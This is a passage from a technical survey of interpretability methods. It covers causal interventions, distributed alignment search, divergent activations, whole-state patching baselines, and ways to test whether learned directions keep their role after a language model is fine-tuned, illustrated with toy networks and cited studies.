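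They also describe the three-unit network as computing x − x + x, where the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds x to the output, the perpendicular direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 subtracts it, and h3 adds it again. On this description the diagonal does carry x, and a swap reveals its contribution because the perpendicular direction no longer cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy example allows both descriptions, but argue that in GPT-2 a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, two distinct components that tend to do different jobs.

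The two groups also disagree about how much the GPT-2 result shows. Wu and colleagues read an interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They warn that a percentage fall in logit difference can look large when the original difference was small. Here the average difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a fall of 46.7 per cent reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. That is a considerable change, even though the model usually still gives the correct name. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads write the position signal, so we shouldn't expect one component alone to reverse the answer.

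A second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, is weaker evidence. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply make the model return the source's answer, and that many directions could do this.

Researchers still disagree about whether a direction carries a variable if the rest of its layer cancels its effect on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues consider it more likely an illusion, since near-perfect cancellation in layer after layer would be surprising. More swaps won't settle this. The diagonal already satisfies Woodward's condition for being a cause, because changing it while holding the perpendicular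 directions fixed changes the output. But we can use that condition only to identify causes among variables we have already chosen, not to choose the variables. The experiment with random weights seems to me the best argument for caution, because a direction is poor evidence of what a layer has learned if it would exist regardless.

### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation (3, 2, 1) could never occur in an ordinary run, since h2 is always 0. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally. They call an activation divergent if it lies outside the network's natural distribution, and show that even simple swaps produce such activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives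 (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes avoids this.

To measure divergence, Grant and colleagues compare patched activations with the natural ones they should resemble. Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance that one would have to move the points in one cloud to make it match another. As a baseline, they calculate the distance between two sets of natural activations. Three methods exceeded it:

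- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation, in Llama 3 8B
- rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation with a few learned features, also in Llama 3 8B
- distributed alignment search with a learned number of coordinates, in the Alpaca experiment on price limits.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For example, if those layers use only the sign of a component, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as a normal one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final output may still affect a layer in between.

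Harmful ("pernicious") divergence activates a hidden pathway. In one of the paper's examples, an activation has four entries (a, b, c, d), and the network assigns it to class A if any of three later units is above zero:

u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The natural class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on u1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on u2. The class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), turn on none of the three units. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to class A, as intended. But this patched activation turns on only u3, which is zero for every natural activation. If we move it to the nearest mixture of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are zero and the network no longer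 assigns it to class A.

The hidden pathway may also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. The patched activation still gives A when the signal is below 0.75 but gives C above that, including at some signal values where no natural activation would give C. An experimenter who tried only weak signals would conclude that the patch worked.

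We can't tell which kind of divergence it is from its size. In the three-unit network, natural activations lie on the line (x, 0, x). Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 units from this line, while swapping the diagonal gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.4 units from it. The h3 swap is the correct one, and it diverges more, but it does no harm because the mismatch in h1 doesn't affect the output.

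Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with a penalty meant to reduce divergence. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In the three-unit example, the average is (5, 0, 5). Swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction in which the activations naturally vary, reaches it exactly.

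In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance along the two relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 per cent in both cases. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes with different spacing. However, the method requires natural examples of every combination of values, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence. Bringing activations closer to the natural ones makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

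### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, swapping only the residual-stream direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, while swapping the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6 per cent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that part of an activation commonly has more effect than the whole, and that the training objective causes most of this excess.

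The reference for comparison is whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the same location with the activation from the source input. It involves no training, so its effect shows how much of the difference between the base and source inputs the network itself passes on through that location.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. To a first approximation,

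effect of the whole activation = w · Δ

effect of direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole space. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole space only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and patching only the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21. Patching the halfway direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, which affects the output but does not differ between the inputs. If instead w = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. The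 halfway direction then combines a disconnected and a dormant direction, as Makelov and colleagues described.

When the angle θ between Δ and w is below 90 degrees, the largest effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the readout, the last activation before the output. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was about 80 degrees. At that angle, a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

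Distributed alignment search tends to find such directions because its usual loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with different objectives from the same random starting points, using 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared each direction's effect with T, the effect of replacing the whole input, which at the readout equals the effect of patching the whole state. With the usual loss, the direction's effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the models' median effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T. With a loss that penalised any departure from T, the median difference from T was 3 per cent.

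They compared the usual search with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six smaller models. The usual search had a significantly larger effect in 16,489 of these combinations. The table shows the pattern for Qwen2.5-0.5B and a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", with average effects given as multiples of T.

| Place | Whole-state patching | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
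|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The last column shows results with attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, fixed at their values from the base run. At "cherished", this removed nearly all of the excess. Patching the learned direction had made the last word attend more to "cherished", whereas whole-state patching barely did. Across all places tested, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the total excess. At the readout, no attention layers remain, so the excess there comes entirely from the geometry described above.

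The excess could also arise if the inputs differed in a second way that lowered the effect of whole-state patching. Some of the number-agreement pairs changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". With pairs that changed only the number, the learned directions still had median effects of 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times T with the original pairs.

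Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. Inside a network, they patch the location alone and together with one other region of the same layer, because two regions may need to change together. They use the larger of the two estimates of the location's contribution as the baseline. Any learned effect beyond this baseline is not extra evidence that the direction carries the variable. If the baseline is near zero, even a clear learned effect is not evidence that the network uses the location.

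By this test, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspect, because patching the whole state there pushed the output the other way. The test cannot identify the diagonal in the three-unit network, because the diagonal and the whole activation both change the output by 4. A direction also isn't necessarily wrong if it has a larger effect than the whole state. The residual-stream direction did too, but the other evidence suggests that it carries the position of the names.

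The whole-state patching baseline also works only when the hypothesis predicts the source's own answer. In the better test of the "same relation?" network, the predicted answer was "no", but patching the whole state would return the source's "yes". An experiment therefore needs some pairs where the predicted answer matches the source's and some where it differs.

### Controls for a careful experiment

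Each control below catches a particular error. Those for probes, deletions and learned maps come from the work described in earlier sections.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Retrain a probe after a deletion | The information was still there, so an unchanged output says little about whether the network needs it |
| Delete the same number of random directions | General damage passes for dependence on the property |
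| Repeat the test with suspected copies or backups also disabled | Compensation hides a real role |
| Use pairs that differ only in the variable | Another property produces the effect |
| Include pairs whose predicted answer differs from both original answers | The direction carries the final answer, not the variable |
| Choose the location on one set of examples and test it on new names and wording | The search has memorised its examples or benefited from many attempts |
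| Run the same search on an untrained network and for an irrelevant variable | A flexible map or a large search creates the success |
| Swap the whole activation at the same place | The learned direction has an effect that the network does not normally produce there |
| Swap the null-space and row-space parts separately, as unit vectors | The effect depends on a difference that later layers ignore |
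| Compare patched activations, and the units they activate, with natural ones | The swap opens a hidden pathway |
| Repeat the swap in many different contexts | A harmful side effect appears only in some of them |
| Freeze attention | The swap works by changing where the model attends |
| Report both changed answers and changes in logits | Accuracy hides an excess, or a large percentage change leaves every answer the same |

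Which controls matter most depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not mind if a swap works through a hidden pathway, as long as it works reliably in the contexts where they plan to use it. For a claim about what the network does on its own, whole-state patching is a sensible first check because it needs no training and only a few extra runs per pair. If patching the whole state has no effect but patching a learned direction within it has a large one, the experimenter should look for cancellation or a hidden pathway before concluding that the network uses the direction.

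## How to test a direction again after fine-tuning

If developers fine-tune a model after a direction has passed these controls, we can check whether the result still holds by repeating the original swap in the new checkpoint, searching for a new direction there, or patching activations from one checkpoint into the other. These methods test different things, and a direction can pass one test and fail another.

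h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the model's activations for input x at the same layer and position before and after fine-tuning, and d_old is the direction found before fine-tuning.

### Keeping the old direction

The simplest design repeats the original swap with the new weights:

h′ = h_new(b) + d_old d_oldᵀ(h_new(s) − h_new(b))

Both the base activation h_new(b) and the source activation h_new(s) come from the new checkpoint, and its later layers finish the run. The input pairs and the high-level model stay the same. A high interchange accuracy shows that this vector still has the same functional role, at least in the contexts tested. Since we fit nothing to the new checkpoint, the high accuracy can't be the result of searching for a vector that works there.

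This advantage depends on when we chose the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes directions fixed before a fine-tune from directions found afterwards by contrasting the fine-tuned model with the original. A direction found afterwards may work well in the fine-tuned model, but that alone is no evidence that it had a role in the original, so we have to run the swap there too. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a direction in fine-tuned models and then showed that it also worked in the original models.

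The same design works for components other than directions, such as attention heads. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) identified groups of attention heads in one model and repeated the same swaps on those heads in three fine-tuned versions.

A low score could mean either that the variable has moved or that the network has stopped using it. A modest drop may only mean that the search had tuned d_old to details of the old weights.

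### Refitting the direction

To find out whether any direction in the new checkpoint does the job, we rerun distributed alignment search there. With the new weights fixed, we choose the unit vector d that minimises the loss from Geiger and colleagues,

loss(d) = −(1/N) Σₖ log p_new(yₖ | bₖ ← sₖ, d)

and measure interchange accuracy for the result, d_new, on new pairs.

If d_new succeeds where d_old failed, the variable has probably moved to a new direction. If both fail, the variable may now occupy several directions or another layer, or the network may not use it. The failed refit rules out only a single direction at this location, and only if the search worked properly.

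Since the search can inflate the score, we should also run it on the old checkpoint, with the same pairs and several random starting points. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also scores a random subspace and a swap that bypasses the proposed mechanism, and credits the learned subspace only with its margin above those scores. Comparing that margin before and after fine-tuning is safer than comparing raw scores, since fine-tuning may also make the model more sensitive to interventions in general.

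### Patching across checkpoints

Cross-checkpoint patching runs both checkpoints on the same input and puts one's activation into the other's run. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, call the checkpoint that supplies the activation the donor and the one that uses it the receiver:

h_rec(x) ← h_don(x)

If we patch every position after some layer, the result is a hybrid network, with the donor's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it. To patch only the component along a direction d, we use

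h′ = h_rec(x) + d dᵀ(h_don(x) − h_rec(x))

We can score the patch by how far it moves the receiver's behaviour towards the donor's. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use a score of this form:

share restored = (F(patched) − F(receiver)) / (F(donor) − F(receiver))

Here F is the measure of behaviour or internal state we care about. A score of 1 means the patch closes the whole gap between the two checkpoints. If they behave alike on an input, there is no gap to close, so we need inputs on which they differ.

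To test what the fine-tuned network's later layers use, we need to patch activations into that network rather than the old one. Suppose we fine-tune the "same relation?" network to say only whether the second pair match. Units h1 and h2 might still compute the first pair's relation, even though the later layers no longer use it. If we patched these units into the old network, it would use them perfectly, but patching the old network's h1 and h2 into the new one would change nothing. Patching into the old network tests only what information the new activations carry, with the old later layers acting as an elaborate probe.

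We also need to patch both ways to locate a change. If old activations at some layer restore the old behaviour in the new checkpoint, fine-tuning may have made all the relevant changes in earlier layers. Or it may also have changed later layers, but not enough to produce the new behaviour from the old activations. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also patch new activations into the old checkpoint. If the earlier layers contain the whole change, this should produce the new behaviour.

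Even then, a patch that restores correct answers may not show that the receiver kept the knowledge, because the donor's activations can carry the answer across. Sharma and Trivedi tested this with models that researchers had trained to lose hazardous knowledge of biology. Patching in activations from the original model, the donor, brought back correct answers to multiple-choice questions. But when the donor was given the options in a different order, one patched model chose the letter that was right for the donor's version 61 per cent of the time and the letter that was right for its own version only 13 per cent of the time.

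Patching finds where a difference between the original and fine-tuned models has an effect, which may not be where training introduced it. A component can matter because it collects signals from earlier components, even if its own weights have hardly changed. Sun and colleagues therefore also transplant a component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the original and measure how much of the difference this restores.

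### Combining a swap with a change of checkpoint

Same-input patching doesn't change a variable that has the same value in both runs. To test whether two directions carry the same variable, we can take the source from one checkpoint and the base from the other, using different inputs. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation for each network and swaps the matching coordinates in both directions. If the variable has one direction in each checkpoint, and we leave out a factor that adjusts for scale, the swap reduces to

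h′ = h_rec(b) + d_rec(d_donᵀh_don(s) − d_recᵀh_rec(b))

This reads the variable's value along the donor's direction and writes it along the receiver's. Grant also includes swaps within each network during training, to separate the parts of the activation that affect behaviour from those that don't. Of the transfers between networks, Grant reports the accuracy of the one that does worst.

A learned one-way map is a weaker test than a two-way method. In Grant's experiment with small recurrent networks trained to count, a one-way map with only two dimensions worked almost perfectly from one network to another, while the two-way method needed about four. A one-way map that replaces the receiver's whole activation only has to find one activation that produces each answer. It can also draw on information that the donor carries but doesn't use.

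### Three altered networks

We can change the "same relation?" network by hand and see which tests detect the change. The old direction is d = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. The later layers use only a = h1 + h2 and b = h3 + h4, so swapping the component along d between inputs has the same effect on the answer as swapping both h1 and h2 between them, and deleting that component has the same effect as setting h1 and h2 to zero.

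Each alteration stands in for something that fine-tuning might do:

- Change the two output weights of −0.99 to +0.99, so that y = max(0, |a − b| + 0.99(a + b)). Now y is 0 only if a and b are both 0, and the network answers "yes" only if both pairs match.
- Exchange the contents of the two pairs of units, so that h1 and h2 compare x3 with x4, and h3 and h4 compare x1 with x2. The later weights would normally have to change too, but this network treats the two pairs alike, so they can stay as they are.
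- Copy h1 and h2 into two spare units, h5 and h6, which were previously 0 for every input. The later layers use each copy at half weight, so a = ½(h1 + h2) + ½(h5 + h6).

All four networks, including the original, do their own tasks perfectly. The table gives the results for every pairing of base and source, with all 16 inputs equally likely. The predictions for interchange accuracy come from the original high-level model.

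| Network and units tested | Probe accuracy for the first pair (%) | Accuracy on own task with the units zeroed (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, h1 and h2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| New output rule, h1 and h2 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Exchanged, h1 and h2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Exchanged, refitted to h3 and h4 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| First pair duplicated, h1 and h2 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

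With the new output rule, a swap sets a to the source's value and leaves b at the base's value. The four combinations are equally common, and the network's output matches the high-level model's in three of them, so the score is 75 per cent. The exception is when both pairs differ, where the high-level model gives "yes" and the network gives "no".

The duplicated network also scores 75, for another reason. If the source and base have different relations in their first pairs, swapping one copy gives a = 0.5, halfway between "same" and "different". When the second pair match, b = 0 and

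y = max(0, 0.5 − 0.495) = 0.005

so the answer is no. When they differ, b = 1 and

y = max(0, 0.5 − 1.485) = 0

so the answer is yes. In both cases the network treats the first pair as different. Swapping "different" into a base whose first pair match therefore works, but the reverse swap always fails, and it makes up a quarter of all swaps.

We can separate the two causes by dividing the swaps into those that should change the answer and those that shouldn't. The network with the new output rule scores 75 per cent on each group, while the duplicated network scores 50 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second. An even simpler test is to compare each network with the high-level model on ordinary inputs, before any swaps. The duplicated network matches the model on all of them, and the network with the new rule matches it on three quarters.

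Refitting the direction can't raise the new rule's score to 100. When an input serves as its own source, the swap changes nothing, so the network keeps its usual answer, which disagrees with the high-level model's when neither pair matches. We need to change the high-level model instead. If we replace its last step with "yes only if both pairs match", the old direction scores 100. It still carries the first pair's relation, but that relation now affects the answer differently.

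A researcher could easily miss this change. If the second pair matches in every base input, the test swaps never produce two mismatched pairs, and the new-rule network scores 100 per cent on the original high-level model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) detected a change of role only by repeating the same intervention during training. Disrupting a language model's activations at the second mention of a name strengthened its preference for the right name early in training but weakened it later.

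Deletion does not detect the duplicate. Setting h1 and h2 to zero halves a, but the network still classifies half the value for "different" as different, so it makes no mistakes. Zeroing both copies reduces accuracy to 50 per cent, and swapping both together brings interchange accuracy back to 100 per cent. With the new rule, deletion does cause errors, but half as many as in the original network. The later layers are no less sensitive to h1 and h2, but the first pair's relation now matters only when the second pair match, whereas it used to matter for every input.

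In cross-checkpoint patching, by contrast, we can patch the whole first layer's activations between the original network and any altered network on the same input, and each network still makes no mistakes on its own task. This includes the exchanged network, because the later layers don't distinguish the pairs. Whole-layer compatibility is therefore weak evidence that each direction has kept its role.

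Using different inputs for the source and base tells us more:

| Altered network and direction | Old source, new base (%) | New source, old base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New output rule, d in both | 75 | 100 |
| Exchanged, d in both | 50 | 50 |
| Exchanged, d in old and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 in new | 100 | 100 |
| First pair duplicated, d in both | 75 | 100 |

For the new output rule, new activations work perfectly in the old network, but old activations don't produce the old behaviour in the new one. The direction still carries the same value, but the later layers now respond to it differently. The duplicated network gets the same two scores because its later layers now rely on two copies. The exchanged network scores 100 both ways once we read and write the first pair's relation along the right direction in each checkpoint.

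### Why the angle is not enough

Finding one direction in each checkpoint and measuring the angle between them would take less work, but the angle doesn't reliably show whether a relation's role has changed. The usual measure is the cosine, d_old · d_new, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The new output rule changes the role of the first pair's relation but leaves its direction where it was, so the cosine is 1. Exchanging the units gives a cosine of 0, although the relation's role stays the same. In the duplicated network, the direction that covers both copies has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one.

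Two perpendicular vectors can even have the same effect in a single network. In the original network, adding 1 to h1 or adding 1 to h2 raises a by 1, and the later layers can't tell the difference. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general condition. For small changes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the output by Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each entry of the activation. Another vector v′ has the same effect when

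J(v′ − v) = 0

so we can add anything in the null space of J to v without changing its effect. If the activation has D entries and J has rank r, these equivalent vectors fill a space of D − r dimensions. Fine-tuning can also change J, in which case the same vector may have a different effect.

Swaps are more selective than additions because they use the direction to read from the source as well as to write to the base. Adding 1 to h1 works as well as adding 1 to h2, but swapping h1 alone gave an interchange accuracy of only 69 per cent. Two directions that steer a model equally well may therefore differ in the information they carry.

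Language models provide examples of both errors. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors with the directions that a light form of fine-tuning learned for the same tasks. On one task, the average cosine was between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four models, yet the two methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a very low cosine between the refusal directions of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Adding the base model's direction still made the fine-tuned model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, but deleting it had no effect on refusals of harmful ones. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports directions in one model that had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, but steering along them had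 no effect on behaviour.

Part of a probe may lie along directions that hardly affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that confining probes to directions with large downstream effects made them much better for steering, while they largely kept their ability to detect the concept. If fine-tuning rotates only the part of a probe that has no downstream effect, the angle between the old and new probes will change even though their functional role is the same.

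Two directions can be perpendicular without being independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one direction could change how strongly later layers represented another perpendicular to it.

If we report a cosine, we need a baseline. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from chance, but the directions are still 87 degrees apart. We also need to know how much the direction varies when we repeat the search on the same model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), steering vectors trained for the same function from different random starts had low cosines with each other. An equally low cosine after fine-tuning would not be evidence that fine-tuning changed the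 direction.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* suggests a broader baseline. Its method creates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then compares a network's distance from its own variant with its distance from the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, either distance should be the smaller one about half the time. On a task with six known algorithms, the method clearly separated the algorithms that sorted a list from those that counted its items. We could use it on two checkpoints to check whether fine-tuning changed the activations more than a harmless alteration does. Because the method compares whole activations, we would still need swaps to test one direction.

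### Training a network to have the role

Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the alignment map until the swaps work. Interchange intervention training does the opposite. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, choose the map in advance and adjust the weights θ to reduce

loss(θ) = Σ ℓ(H(b ← s), L_θ(b ← s))

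over pairs of bases and sources. The function ℓ penalises differences between the high-level model's answer after a swap and the network's. If this loss is zero for every pair, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen map.

Their example is a network that should answer "yes" only if both inputs are 1. It computes

h1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2

h2 = 0.05x1 + 0.5x2

and answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right, but swaps are less successful. If we take h1 from (1, 0) and put it into a run on (0, 1), both variables should now be 1, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the answer is no. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an interchange accuracy of 81.25 per cent. After a single training step on a swap, the weights are slightly larger and the threshold slightly lower. The same swap now gives about 1.08 against a threshold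 of 0.95, and interchange accuracy is 100 per cent. The network's answers to ordinary inputs haven't changed.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to tasks involving images, commands in a grid world and relations between sentences. The method did better than training on extra examples or on extra prediction tasks derived from the same high-level models. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it in a model for people with type 1 diabetes.

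Developers could add this loss during fine-tuning to keep a variable in the same place with the same effect. Researchers could also use it to produce checkpoints in which they know the variable's role, then check whether the old-direction test, refitting and cross-checkpoint patching give the right answers. Both uses require a high-level model as a training target, and the guarantee covers only the swaps on which the loss is zero.

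## What comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning have found

Few studies have repeated an interchange test on a single direction before and after fine-tuning. Most comparisons test groups of attention heads or whole layers, and some check only whether a probe can still decode a concept. There is therefore better evidence that these larger components keep their roles through fine-tuning than that single directions do.

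### Attention heads that kept their roles

Prakash and colleagues made an early case that fine-tuning preserves functional roles, using a task called entity tracking. A language model reads where seven objects are, in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then has to say what one of the boxes contains. The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations with users. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. FLoat-7B was trained on the same arithmetic, but with all its weights free to change. Neither training set was designed to teach entity tracking, yet both arithmetic models got much better at it.

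In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do the task without the other heads. They tested this by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average and measuring the accuracy that remained. The circuit's faithfulness is this accuracy divided by the whole model's. They then repeated the test on the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, without refitting anything.

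| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model (%) | 72 heads alone (%) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66 | 66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82 | 73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82 | 72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same size scored 1 per cent or less. In the arithmetic models, the original 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B but fell about 10 points short of the full fine-tuned models. When the researchers searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had apparently added heads to the circuit.

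The same heads could still have a different function after fine-tuning, so the researchers also swapped activations. Suppose that in the base input, Boxes X, Y and Z contain a document, a pot and a cross, and the question is about Box X. In the source input, Boxes A, B and C contain a book, a cup and a computer, and the question is about Box C. If the heads carry the object itself, the swap should produce "computer", the source's answer. If they carry the object's position in the list, it should produce "cross", the third object in the base input, which is not the original answer to either question.

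In Llama-7B, about 70 per cent of the heads in two of the circuit's four groups carried information about the object's position in the list. The heads in the group that writes the answer carried information about the object itself. The model therefore seems to work out the right object's position, pass it to the end of the text, and use it to fetch the object. The same heads responded to the same swaps in the same way in all three fine-tuned models. The heads that fetch the object had become better at it, by about 20 per cent in Goat-7B. The extra heads in the arithmetic models did the same jobs as the original ones.

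Finally, the researchers patched the outputs of heads in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B's run on the same input. Patching only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and patching the heads that pass on the position produced a smaller gain. Fine-tuning evidently kept this information in directions that Llama-7B's later layers can use.

The patches are weaker evidence about where the improvement came from. The heads that fetch the object write almost directly to the output, so patching in their activations from a more accurate model transfers its correct answers, regardless of which earlier step made them correct. The patches also went only into the original model, so they don't test how the fine-tuned models' later layers would use the original model's activations.

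Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and they say that more of both are needed to show whether such stability is typical. This was also a fairly easy case for stability, because nothing in the training pushed the heads towards a different role.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained models to do a task through as few internal connections as possible. In each round, it cut the least important connections by replacing the signal on them with its value on a matched input that has a different answer. It then trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining connections. It kept a cut only if task accuracy stayed within five points and general text prediction barely worsened.

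Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average about an eighth as many connections as those the best standard method found in the original weights. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the change in the weights accounts for most of the difference. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, 24 heads were enough after training, 17 of them with documented roles, while a circuit of matching accuracy in the original weights needed 61 heads.

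The model's behaviour hardly changed, but the number of heads that could produce it fell by more than half. Senthil Kumar notes that fine-tuning can make an earlier map of a circuit out of date. Because this training was designed to reorganise the model, the result doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect.

### Old directions in new checkpoints

Du and colleagues came closest to retesting old directions. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions given some or all of the usual fine-tuning for chat models. They first tested factual knowledge by giving each model pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asking whether each was true. Then they patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, at one layer and word position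 at a time, to see where this moved the answer towards "true".

The maps of effective locations were almost the same before and after fine-tuning. For the Llama models, the correlations were between 0.98 and 1.00 on all seven sets of statements. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because the researchers first set effects in the lower half of the range to zero, so locations with little effect in both models match exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest difference at any location was between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the set of statements.

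Du and colleagues also patched activations between checkpoints. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned one, but patches in the other direction often failed. They conclude that fine-tuning kept the old representations usable and added new ones. In the entity-tracking study, however, patches from the fine-tuned models into the original did work, so whether such patches work seems to depend on the task or on what one patches.

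For truthfulness, the researchers took the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. This direction was very similar in the base and fine-tuned models, and the base model's version was effective for changing the fine-tuned model's judgments. For refusal, the base model's direction could make the fine-tuned model refuse more, but deleting it did not remove the refusals. The fine-tuned model's refusal direction did work in the base model.

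Du and colleagues suggest as an explanation that models learn facts and a sense of what is true mostly from their original training, and that fine-tuning leaves these largely unchanged but develops or alters the mechanism for refusing. The base model's refusal direction may therefore have had little functional role to preserve. This is plausible, but it rests on one concept of each kind.

These experiments added or deleted directions, which is less specific than swapping activations between inputs. A model whose judgments change when we add a vector may still get the information from somewhere else on ordinary inputs.

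*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) patched a single direction between checkpoints. The direction, d, is the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, scaled to length one. The researchers ran the fine-tuned model and replaced its activations' component along d with the base model's. On text like the fine-tuning data, this worsened the model's predictions much more than comparison replacements did. In the Gemma 3 models, replacing the component along any direction did some harm, which the researchers attribute to fine-tuning having moved the activations a long way, but replacing it along d still had a clearly larger effect. The new behaviour therefore depends on d. However, the researchers found d by comparing the two checkpoints, so the result doesn't show whether a direction with an established role in the base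 model kept that role after fine-tuning.

### Putting the original activations back

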